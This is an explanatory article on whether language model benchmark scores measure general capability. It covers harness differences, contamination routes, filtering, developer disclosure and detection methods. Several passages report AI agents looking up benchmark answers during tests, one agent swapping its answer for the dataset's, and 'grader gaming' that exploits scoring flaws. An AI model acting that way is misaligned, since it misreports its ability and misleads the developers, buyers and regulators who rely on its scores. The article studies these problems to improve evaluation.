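# Language model benchmarks as a universal measure of capability

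## What would make a benchmark score a universal metric of capability?

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models. It has a fixed or regularly renewed set of tasks, a rule for grading the answers, and a metric that turns the grades into a number, such as 72% correct. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can attempt almost any task that can be put into words, so their benchmarks range from school chemistry to repairing software. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to land surveyors, who cut a groove in a surface, the bench mark, and measured heights from it.

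Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and many readers take a high score to mean that the model is capable in general. These readers are treating the benchmark as a universal metric of capability. Researchers disagree about whether any score can support that interpretation, partly because they dispute facts, such as how much test material was in models' training data, and partly because people use the same score for different purposes.

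### From a question to a score

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Each item consists of a question, four options and the answer key. For example, one question in the US foreign policy set is how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The correct option is A, that it damaged support for the American model of political economy and capitalism.

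A program called the harness gives the model a prompt that opens with a line naming the subject, continues with five solved questions to show the format, and ends with the foreign policy question, its options and the word "Answer:". The model then computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The grader takes the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer and awards a point if it is A. The harness repeats this for all 14,079 questions in the test portion. The metric is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly.

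The grading rule matters even here. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, compared three harnesses on MMLU. The original code worked as above. Stanford's version counted only the token the model would produce next, so a model got no credit if its most likely token was an irrelevant word, even if it ranked the correct letter above the other three. A version from the non-profit lab EleutherAI compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.6%, 63.7% and 48.8% respectively. On the EleutherAI version it also fell behind Falcon-40B, which it beat on the other two. EleutherAI has since changed its code to match the original.

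Current tests have more parts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the model usually writes out its reasoning and a small program extracts the final letter, as Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the model works as an agent. It needs a scaffold (the tools, prompts and control loop that let it act) and a contained computer environment to act in. The grader then runs software tests on the code. Some other benchmarks use a second language model as the grader, and the choice of that model can change the score.

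### Why the test has to stay out of training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, much of it text from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections whenever it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model. Post-training refines the base model into something useful, such as an assistant. Developers train it further on selected examples, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer and give the reward.

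Test items can enter at either stage, through a web page in the pre-training text or through a problem set in post-training. The harm is easy to state in statistical terms. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish the error a tester observes from the error the tester wants to know. For a model f and n items, each with a question x and a correct answer y, the observed error is

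R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Accuracy is one minus this number. The quantity of interest is R(f), the average error over all the questions of that sort that the test makers might have drawn. The observed error is a fair estimate of it under three conditions: the items had no influence on the model, they are independent draws from one population of questions, and there are enough of them. A model that has memorised the answer key violates the condition of no influence. Its observed error is zero whatever its true error may be.

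The number of questions in a test limits how precisely it can measure capability. The standard error, by the usual formula for a proportion, is about three percentage points for a score of 77% on GPQA Diamond and about 0.4 points for a score of 44% on MMLU, which has far more questions. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one OpenAI model on GPQA Diamond, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

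Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items, their answers or close copies. Leakage is the wider term for any route by which questions or answers reach a model, including during the test, as when an agent with web access finds the dataset online. Benchmark-targeted training uses material that resembles the benchmark but includes none of its test items. For example, a developer might train a model on thousands of fresh exam questions in the style of MMLU, which breaks no rule but raises the score relative to a model without that practice.

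Reproducibility is the degree to which independent testers get the same score for the same model on the same benchmark. The LLaMA figures above show that it can fail without contamination.

A clean and reproducible test can also stop distinguishing between the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its best models are statistically alike and near the highest level observed. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the top and fifth-placed models divided by the standard error of that gap. Higher values mean more saturation. A gap equal to its standard error gives 0.37, and a gap three times as large gives almost zero. By this index, nearly half of 60 text benchmarks showed saturation. That share depends on the decision to replace the number of items with its square root, which enlarges the standard errors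 and makes saturation easier to find. Using the full number of items changed the ordering of benchmarks from least to most saturated only a little, but just 18% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands.

### Three claims in one number

Someone who treats a score as a universal metric is making three claims at once:

- **Comparability.** A score of 70 for one model and 65 for another reflects a difference between the models, and not a difference in harness, grader or preparation for the test.
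- **Transfer of rankings.** The model that leads on this test will lead on other tests too.
- **Capability.** The score is evidence of what the model can do outside the test.

Any of these can fail while another holds, as the difference between absolute scores and rankings shows. An absolute score is the number itself, which depends on how hard the items are and how much guessing helps. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, got 43.9% on MMLU, where blind guessing earns 25%. A model that knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same. A ranking keeps only the order of the models, so it can stay the same when a new test changes every score. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, cites the standard example: when researchers built new test sets for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points but the order of the models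 barely changed. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that rankings are the main thing benchmarks produce. But a ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough for a given purpose.

Whether a benchmark score measures capability is a question of construct validity, a term from psychological testing for the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability a test is meant to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the argument as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured scores M of a set of models F support an inference I only together with further assumptions A. For example, MMLU's professional medicine questions come from practice material for the US medical licensing exam. By itself, a high score on them supports a prediction about more questions of that type. Concluding that the model could do a doctor's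 work requires assuming that the exam covers the relevant parts of that work, and that skill at choosing among four answers carries over to treating patients, where no list of answers is given. Anyone drawing that conclusion has to find evidence for each assumption or narrow the conclusion. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, recommends that benchmark developers justify the construct validity of their benchmarks.

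Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to describe how performance in tests before release often seems to overstate a system's usefulness, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

### From speech recognition to the web

Benchmarks entered computing as a way for buyers to compare machines. They ran the same program on several machines to see which was worth the money, and the practice was fairly common by 1976, according to Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. A forerunner in machine learning was Bill Highleyman, who worked on handwriting recognition around 1959 and mailed his dataset to other researchers.

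The modern benchmark dates from the 1980s, when funders had grown wary of AI research because it had promised more than it delivered. According to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, proposed judging speech recognition projects by their performance on shared data. One result was TIMIT, a collection of 6,300 spoken sentences from 630 people, first released on CD-ROM in 1988. It was divided into data for building systems and data for testing them, a split that later benchmarks copied. Researchers had at first objected to two tests a year, but they were soon testing themselves every hour. Accounts differ on whether DARPA's benchmarks helped the field. Barocas and colleagues credit Wayne's programme with allowing funding to restart, while Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking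 To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that AI's poor results on a 1987 DARPA speech benchmark helped bring on a long slump.

ImageNet is the best-known success of benchmarking. In its yearly contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The best error rate in the first two years was 25.8%. In 2012 AlexNet, the only entry to use deep learning (neural networks with many layers), reached 16.4%, about ten points better than the runner-up (*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, 2019). Within two years nearly every entry used deep learning.

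Language benchmarks became obsolete faster. Models passed the human score on GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks, in about a year, and its harder successor, SuperGLUE, lasted little longer. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to be broader and more difficult. Versions of GPT-3 with up to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored at chance, and even the largest version scored far below the 89.8% that the designers estimated for experts.

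By then the old separation of training and test data had broken down. In the ImageNet period, entrants normally trained on data the organisers supplied. Language models train on enormous collections of web text, and students had gathered MMLU's questions from free online sources. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI searched GPT-3's training text for 13-word sequences that also occurred in the tests and tried to remove them. The researchers dropped several benchmarks from the paper because they overlapped almost completely with the training data. Outside testers generally cannot make even this check, because they do not know what a model was trained on. One model now also handles many tasks, so testers often average results across them. The overall ranking then depends on which tasks and models they include.

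Since then, the tests have changed along with the products. RLHF Book's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes how tests of the most advanced models moved from chat and basic knowledge in 2022, through hard mathematics and code, to agents that carry out whole pieces of work. GPQA stayed difficult for models for an unusually long time, but Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* counts it as clearly saturated.

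### Who relies on scores, and what they disagree about

Developers use benchmarks most heavily, choosing training data, settings and the version to release by the results, according to the RLHF Book lecture. Buyers see only the published scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that companies choose coding tools using the same scores that AI labs use to promote them. Safety teams need to know when a model becomes capable of something dangerous. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes tracking and forecasting coding ability as an important part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators will use benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, as Eriksson and colleagues explain.

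These users need different things from a score. In interviews for Hardy, Reuel and colleagues' *More than Marketing?* (2024), practitioners in every setting used benchmarks to compare models. Academics found public benchmarks suitable for tracking research progress, while people in product and policy work often judged them inadequate for substantive decisions. Koyejo, who worked on that study, points out that mistakes affect different people. A developer who misreads a score during training loses some time and computing power. If a regulator or safety team clears a system that was not ready, the public suffers the consequences, and a regulator has less opportunity than a company to try the system out first.

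Three positions follow from this history. Hardt's, as Quanta Magazine summarises it, is that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but not unfixable. This is right only if some practical change in how people build or run tests can restore at least a trustworthy ranking. Raji and colleagues hold that no dataset can represent general ability because, unlike recognising digits or transcribing speech, it has no definite boundary from which to draw a fair sample of tasks. If so, benchmark scores would not support claims about general capability even if every leaked item and grading error were removed. The third position is that decision-makers should replace scores with other evidence, such as trials in the setting where the system will work and records of what it does there. Its supporters have to show that such evidence can be comparable between models and available early enough to act on, the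 two advantages that made benchmarks attractive.

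## How do test questions and answers reach a model?

Researchers publish most benchmarks so that others can check their results, and developers collect much of their training data from the public web, so test items can end up in training data without anyone intending it. Some leakage may be deliberate. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) lists the intentional use of test items to raise leaderboard scores among the common mechanisms. Someone who sees only the score usually can't tell whether leakage was deliberate or accidental.

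### Routes into the training data

Benchmark makers usually post their files on Hugging Face or on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A crawler that gathers pages for pre-training can pick up those files or copies that other users have made. Some makers release the data only on request, but anyone who gets access can repost it, intentionally or not, as *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) points out.

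Reddy and Karmakar estimated what share of MMLU's test questions appear on the web with their answers. They sampled 513 questions, nine from each subject, and searched the web for the first 150 characters of each. They counted a question as exposed if the top five results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact text of the right answer. By that rule, 13.8% were exposed. This figure describes the web, not any model's training data, and it is probably low because the search would miss reworded copies.

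Solutions and discussions spread the answers further. The system card for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 (the technical report released with it) gives an example. A question from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a probability written in lowest terms. The model made a mistake in its working and reached 27,903/32,768, which would make the sum 60,671, but it then gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic took the mismatch as a sign of memorisation. It investigated and found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers still in the training data after filtering.

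The model-written answers are part of a growing class of derived material that also includes paraphrases, translations and synthetic data (training text that a model has generated). A model that has memorised a test item can reproduce it in text that another developer then trains on. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) warns that distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can spread items even from benchmarks with restricted access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists synthetic data from other models among the training sources. Tracing a leak could therefore require knowing what those earlier models were trained on, though the card doesn't show that the synthetic data contained any test items.

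Test items can also enter post-training data when the training tasks and the benchmark's questions come from the same source. For example, a developer who trained a model on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam could include some of MMLU's medicine questions without looking at MMLU.

Sometimes a model has trained on the documents used to write a benchmark's questions, but not on the questions themselves. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes a private genetics benchmark built from published case reports. Keeping the benchmark secret does not help if the model has already trained on those reports. Such training is acceptable if the benchmark is meant to test medical knowledge, but it undermines a test of reasoning from evidence to an unfamiliar diagnosis.

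The last route is testing itself. Anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet sends every question to the developer's servers. The developer may store the questions and train later models on them, as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues note in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2025). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says that the training data included data from users who had opted in. Testers normally keep the answer key, so mostly questions leak this way, and somebody would still have to answer them. Even so, some researchers would count every test sent to a developer as leaked.

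### How developers filter out test data

The standard filter looks for n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words or tokens) that a training document shares with a test. OpenAI used 13-word sequences for GPT-3. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed any document that contained exact copies of five or more question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. For tests with longer items, it compared 20-token sequences and dropped documents with more than 40% overlap. Staff then searched the remaining data by hand and found low levels of contamination for many benchmarks.

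A made-up item shows the weakness of matching words. Suppose a test includes this question:

*A train leaves the station at noon travelling at 60 miles per hour. How far has it gone by 3 pm?*

The question has 21 words and therefore 14 overlapping eight-word sequences. An exact copy on a web page contains all 14, and the filter removes the page. Now suppose that a tutoring site has this version:

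*Setting off at midday, a train covers 60 miles every hour. What distance has it travelled by three in the afternoon?*

The answer is still 180 miles, but the two versions never share more than two words in a row ("a train", "60 miles" and "has it"), so the overlap is 0 out of 14 and the page stays in the training data. A translation would also pass the filter. A developer could shorten the sequences to two words, but the filter would then flag every page that mentions 60 miles. Longer sequences make the filter easier to evade, because changing every twentieth word leaves no 20-word sequence intact.

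Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a model with 13 billion parameters to GPT-4's level. Even without rewording, a forum thread about one question would pass Anthropic's filter, which has a threshold of five exact pairs. Anthropic also found that formatting differences had let documents through.

Canary strings avoid the matching problem by labelling the data. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can find and discard any document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the practice in 2022. The method works only if everyone who copies the items also copies the string. Zhang and colleagues note that people can easily remove the string, and that a benchmark's source material never had it.

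Developers also disagree about whether to use canaries. *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce a canary string. Gemini can do so because Google filters by the text of the questions and chooses not to filter by canary. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defended this as the stronger method, because it finds a question whether or not the string is present. The post responds that canaries also mark related material, such as discussions of a benchmark, that a search for exact questions would miss. Because the two methods miss different documents, a developer has good reason to use both.

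Anthropic's case is harder to explain, since the company says it did filter on canaries. But a model that can recite the string has not necessarily seen the test, because people also quote canary strings in articles about them.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can only estimate contamination from a model's behaviour, so they depend on developers to report train-test overlap, the extent to which test data appears in the training data. Zhang and colleagues examined what 30 developers had published about their flagship models by September 2024. A developer passed if it released its training data, or if it reported overlap on the benchmarks it used and clearly described its method.

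Nine of the 30 developers passed. Four of them had released their training data, and the other five (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Apple and Writer) had published an analysis or an account of their filtering. Most of the 21 that failed, including Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI, had published no analysis.

This standard was easy to meet, because the researchers did not judge whether the methods were good. OpenAI met it for GPT-4, yet Zhang and colleagues also use GPT-4 as a cautionary example. OpenAI had reported no contamination on a set of problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. A later check showed that the model solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

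By 2026 some developers were disclosing more about contamination. Anthropic described its filters and their failures in the Opus 4.5 system card but did not give an overlap figure for each benchmark. Opus 4.6 then scored 99.79% on the 2025 AIME, and Anthropic warned that contamination may have inflated the result. The warning was candid, but readers cannot tell from it how much to discount the score. *Benchmark Contamination*, an online digest, reports that the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, describes some leakage as inevitable despite filtering.

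Disclosure is still poor overall. Angulo and colleagues examined 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluation reports. Two independent coders checked what each document disclosed about the first capability score it reported. Only 5% of the documents fully addressed whether test items were in the training data, and 21% at least mentioned it. None covered all five forms of leakage in the researchers' scheme, which also includes source documents and answers found during the test.

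The two studies support the conclusion that a reader of a published score usually can't find out how much of the test the model had seen. The difference between nine models in 30 and one document in 20 doesn't show a decline, because Zhang and colleagues judged developers leniently, while Angulo and colleagues applied a demanding standard to a single score per document. The coders in the newer study also disagreed often. On the question about test items in training data, they gave the same grade to 69% of the documents.

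Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form to accompany each score, with "unknown" as a valid answer. Outside testers could complete the form without knowing every answer, and their "unknown" entries would show which questions only the developer can answer.

### Answers found during the test

Even if a model's training data contains no test questions or answers, the model can still find the answers on the web during the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this solution contamination. CAISI found in its test records that models had looked up walkthroughs for cybersecurity challenges and newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. It distinguishes this from grader gaming, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring without solving the task.

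The benchmark's makers can't rule out such leakage in advance, because it depends on the model, its tools and what is online that day. Angulo and colleagues conclude that for each run, testers have to restrict network access and read the record of what the model did.

In 2025, Han and colleagues made an early measurement of how often three search agents from the company Perplexity retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face. The agents did so on about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 2% to 4% on GPQA. In one case, an agent compared its own answer with the one in the dataset and then gave the dataset's answer.

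To check whether agents did better on leaked questions only because those questions were easier, the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Since the leak affected only about 3% of the questions, it changed the overall score by at most half a point, though even that can matter when leading models have similar scores. The count is also incomplete because it covers only one website. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools could not read it.

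In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for contamination more widely, on six medical benchmarks. They separated three things an agent might find: links that identify the benchmark, the text or source of the question, and the question together with its answer. In their main experiments, with Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, an older benchmark based on medical exams, and to about 3% of those from MedQA. But when the researchers ran Google's Gemini Deep Research on a sample of 100 MedQA questions, it visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of them, so the benchmark alone does not determine the rate.

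Their headline figure, that leakage can inflate scores by up to 4%, needs more caution. It matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam (24.8%) and its score on the 77 that showed no sign of leakage (20.8%). These are different sets of questions, so the gap measures the effect of leakage only if they are equally hard. On MedQA and MedMCQA, scores were higher on the questions without leakage than on the full set. The detector also found the actual answer for only three of the 149 Humanity's Last Exam questions, which could add two points at most.

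BrowseComp is especially hard to protect because OpenAI designed it to test whether agents can find obscure facts online, so testers can't switch off the web. In March 2026 Anthropic reran its checks on Claude Opus 4.6 with a better detector, found more answers that the model had reached by what the company calls "unintended solutions", and lowered the published scores. It made similar corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

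| Model and set-up | Newly flagged answers | Correct when run again | Original score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | not run again | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | 8 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | not run again | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | 5 | 82.62% | 82.07% |

Every change is smaller than one point, and none affects the order of the two models. The counts include only cases that Anthropic's first detector missed, so they are not totals. Anthropic marked the single agents' flagged answers as wrong. For the teams of agents, it blocked the leaking pages and reran the questions, and 13 of the 22 answers were still correct. Marking every flagged answer as wrong therefore probably lowers a score too much, although a rerun also gives the model a second chance.

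Blocking known pages that contain the answers still leaves unknown ones accessible. A stricter option is to replace the live web with a fixed library, as BrowseComp-Plus does with about 100,000 documents that people have checked. The agent then can't find new copies of the answers online, but it can still recall them from training. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes research in which three Chinese models answered many BrowseComp questions after very few searches, as if they were checking answers they had memorised. On LiveBrowseComp, a time-sensitive alternative, the agents no longer answered quickly and searched for much longer. This contrast suggests that a high score on a search test can partly reflect what a model learned in training, though it doesn't prove memorisation, because the newer questions may also be harder.

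### Practising for the test

Training aimed at a benchmark can raise a model's score even if no test questions have leaked. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the model has to infer a rule from a few pairs of grids. The organisation behind it publishes some puzzles and scores models on others that it keeps private. Anthropic disclosed that it trained Opus 4.6 on the public puzzles for ARC-AGI-1. It did no specific training for the second version. The model scored 94% on the first version and 69% on the second, but the second is also harder, so the gap doesn't measure how much the training helped.

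A model that has practised on questions in a benchmark's format still has to solve test questions it hasn't seen, so its score is a fair estimate of how it would do on more questions of the same sort. But the score is not comparable with that of a model that has not practised. Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 72%, both without practice. A's developer then trains it on thousands of fresh questions in the same format, and its score rises to 75%. A now leads, although the same practice might have taken B to 77%. Both scores are accurate, but they would mislead a buyer choosing between the models for other work. One proposed correction is to give every model the same practice before the test.

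Practice can also change what a test measures. Angulo and colleagues describe models that do well on newly written word problems but often fail when the names or numbers are changed or an irrelevant clause is added. These models seem to have learned the template instead of the reasoning, which Angulo and colleagues count as a form of contamination. That is a broad use of the word, since no test item has leaked, but preparation and contamination are hard to distinguish in practice. A developer who asks a model to write practice questions from a syllabus is preparing for the test. If the model works from the test items instead, it produces close copies, but the two sets of questions may look much the same to anyone who inspects them later.

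## How is contamination detected, and how much does it raise scores?

Because developers disclose so little, outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour. Most detection methods address only whether the model saw an item in training, but a reader also needs to know how much that exposure changed the score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) separates the two problems, because a model can see an item in training and still answer it no better than before.

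### Signs that a model has seen a test

A language model's loss on a text is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the successive tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens. A model that gives each token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives each token 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so an unusually low loss on test items suggests that the model trained on them.

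But stock phrases and familiar formats also produce a low loss, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a low loss need not mean memorisation. A tester can compare the test items with newly written ones, but must assume that the two sets are otherwise equally predictable. The tester also needs the model's probabilities, which are often unavailable for closed models.

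Oren and colleagues (2024) instead use the order of the items in the test file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should, on average, assign it no higher probability than a shuffled order. When a tester compares the published order with 99 random shuffles, the published order should therefore rank as the most probable in only about one test in 100. This gives the tester a known false-alarm rate, which few of these methods provide. The test cannot detect contamination if the developer shuffled the items before training.

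Some detection methods need only the model's text output. A tester can show the model the first half of an item and ask for the rest, but a model can often predict the second half without having seen the item. For example, "A train leaves the station at noon travelling at 60 miles per hour" has an obvious continuation, a question about how far the train has gone by some later time.

Another approach is to hide part of a test item and ask the model to supply it. Reddy and Karmakar tried this with six models on their sample of 513 MMLU questions. In one version, they hid a wrong option and told the model which option was right. In the other, they hid the longest content word in the question. They flagged a question if the model's guess shared at least half its words with the hidden option or matched the hidden word exactly. They flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions per model and concluded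 that the models had memorised the vast majority of the questions.

That conclusion is too strong. For the blanked word, the study used a chance rate of about 0.002%, as if the model were drawing words at random from its vocabulary. In the train question the longest word is "travelling", which any fluent reader could supply. And if the visible options were 120, 180 and 240 miles, 60 would be a sensible guess for the hidden one. The study should have compared these results with the same model's success on fresh questions of the same type, but it didn't. Reproducing a hidden wrong option exactly is better evidence, because a wrong answer can be worded in many ways. The models did this 14.2% of the time on average.

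Testers can also change the questions and see whether the score drops. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions, once in different words and once with the key subjects described indirectly instead of named. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Qwen3-235B, which scored highest on the originals, fell from 83.3% to 68.8% on the indirect versions.

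Some of this drop could come from the rewriting. An indirect description adds a step to the problem, and a model that rewrites questions can introduce mistakes. GPT-4o gained almost nine points on the paraphrases it had written. The study's results are also inconsistent. Its breakdown by subject gives an average of 66.0% on the original questions, which would make the drop on the indirect versions 11.5 points instead of 7.

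When a benchmark tests agents, testers can search the record of each run for signs of a leak. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build AI agents, scans for suspicious strings and has people review the hits. The scan was deliberately set to flag too much rather than too little, and it produced 348 hits across seven tasks. The reviewers found no real leaks. Some false alarms came from the phrase "ground truth", which agents had used for test cases they had invented.

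A language model can do some of this reading. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives a judge model a scale from 0 to 3. Suspected memorisation gets at least a 1. An agent gets a 2 if it reaches forbidden material but could not pass the task with it, and a 3 only if it found the answer and passed as a result. The scale is useful because it grades the consequence of a leak as well as its presence.

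### Base models that recite the test

A model provides stronger evidence of contamination when it writes out test items that were not in its prompt. Qin and colleagues looked for this in four public base models: Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

When a prompt consists of a few solved examples and a test question, the harness normally stops the output once the model has answered. Qin and colleagues let the model keep writing. Base models continue the pattern in their prompt, so they tend to produce more questions and answers in the same format. The researchers compared these extra questions with the test set, excluding the items in the prompt.

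One of their prompts came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming tasks, and called for a function that adds up the character codes of the capital letters in a string. ERNIE wrote the function, then wrote out the next four problems in the test set, in order, with the benchmark's own solutions. In the first of these, about fruit in a basket, it reproduced the original's misspelling of "example" as "examble". In another run, ERNIE answered a question from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, and then wrote 15 more items, 14 of which matched the test set completely.

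An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer in one generated item. The researchers ignored differences in capitals and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For HumanEval, the code had to match the benchmark's reference solution, so a different program that worked did not count.

They applied the method to 20 benchmarks. The table gives the share of leaked items in six of them, followed by each model's average over all 20. GSM8K contains school mathematics word problems, MATH-500 contains competition problems, and GPQA-Main is a larger version of GPQA Diamond.

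| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average Anti-Hack score | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

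The Anti-Hack score is the benchmark score with every leaked item marked wrong but still counted in the total. By this measure, ERNIE falls from first place to last.

ERNIE could hardly have produced this material without training on it. It also reproduces items in the order of the test set, which suggests that its training data included copies of the files themselves, not just scattered web pages that quote them. The study doesn't show how the files got into the training data or whether anyone at Baidu knew.

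The exact percentages depend on the method. HumanEval+ has the same 164 questions as HumanEval but runs more tests on the code, and its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced the question text for 98.8% of HumanEval+ items, but only 6.1% met the strict rule. As a result, ERNIE's Anti-Hack score is 78.66 on HumanEval+ and 3.66 on HumanEval, although it had seen nearly all the questions in both.

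Qin and colleagues also varied the output limit by benchmark, allowing 4,096 tokens per run on GPQA-Main but only 256 on MMLU, which left models little room to recite. They used the same settings for all four models on each benchmark, so comparisons between models are more reliable than comparisons between benchmarks. They acknowledge that a rate of zero means only that the probe detected no contamination.

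The rule produces false alarms on one benchmark, WinoGrande, which consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. For example, one sentence is about a surgeon who gets "the easier cases", and the other says "harder". A model that sees one sentence can often write the other. For each of the four models, the rule flags 13% to 14% of WinoGrande as leaked. Qin and colleagues say that these matches should not count as evidence, but they still subtract them in the Anti-Hack averages. This subtraction accounts for more than a third of the small losses of DeepSeek and Hy3.

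The evidence that leakage occurs is stronger than the evidence for the title's claim that it is accelerating. Tests of four base models at a single point in time can't establish a trend, and only two of the models show extensive recitation.

### Why the Anti-Hack score is a penalty

Marking leaked items wrong underestimates a model's ability, because the model could have solved many of them without the leak. Models with little detected leakage, for example, get most GSM8K questions right.

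Suppose that a share L of the items leaked, that the model gets a fraction a of those right, and that it would have got a fraction c right without the leak. Then:

- Anti-Hack penalty = L × a
- Inflation = L × (a − c)

The two are equal only if c is zero. A tester can observe L and a, at least roughly, but not c, because there is no copy of the model trained without the leaked data.

ERNIE's result on GSM8K shows how much the Anti-Hack score can exceed the effect of leakage in the points it removes. ERNIE scored 91.21% on the benchmark's 1,319 items, which is 1,203 correct answers, and its Anti-Hack score of 17.21% counts only 227 of them. The model therefore got 976 of the roughly 1,056 leaked items right, or about 92%, and 227 of the other 263 or so, or about 86%. If those other items were unseen and equally hard, the model's clean score would be about 86%. Leakage would then have added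 about 5 points, while the Anti-Hack score subtracts 74.

The same calculation for the four benchmarks with the most leakage gives very different results:

| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Score | Anti-Hack score | Correct on leaked items | Correct on other items | Implied inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | 99% | 97% | 1 point |
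| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | 92% | 86% | 5 points |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2 | 32.8 | 76% | 50% | 9 points |

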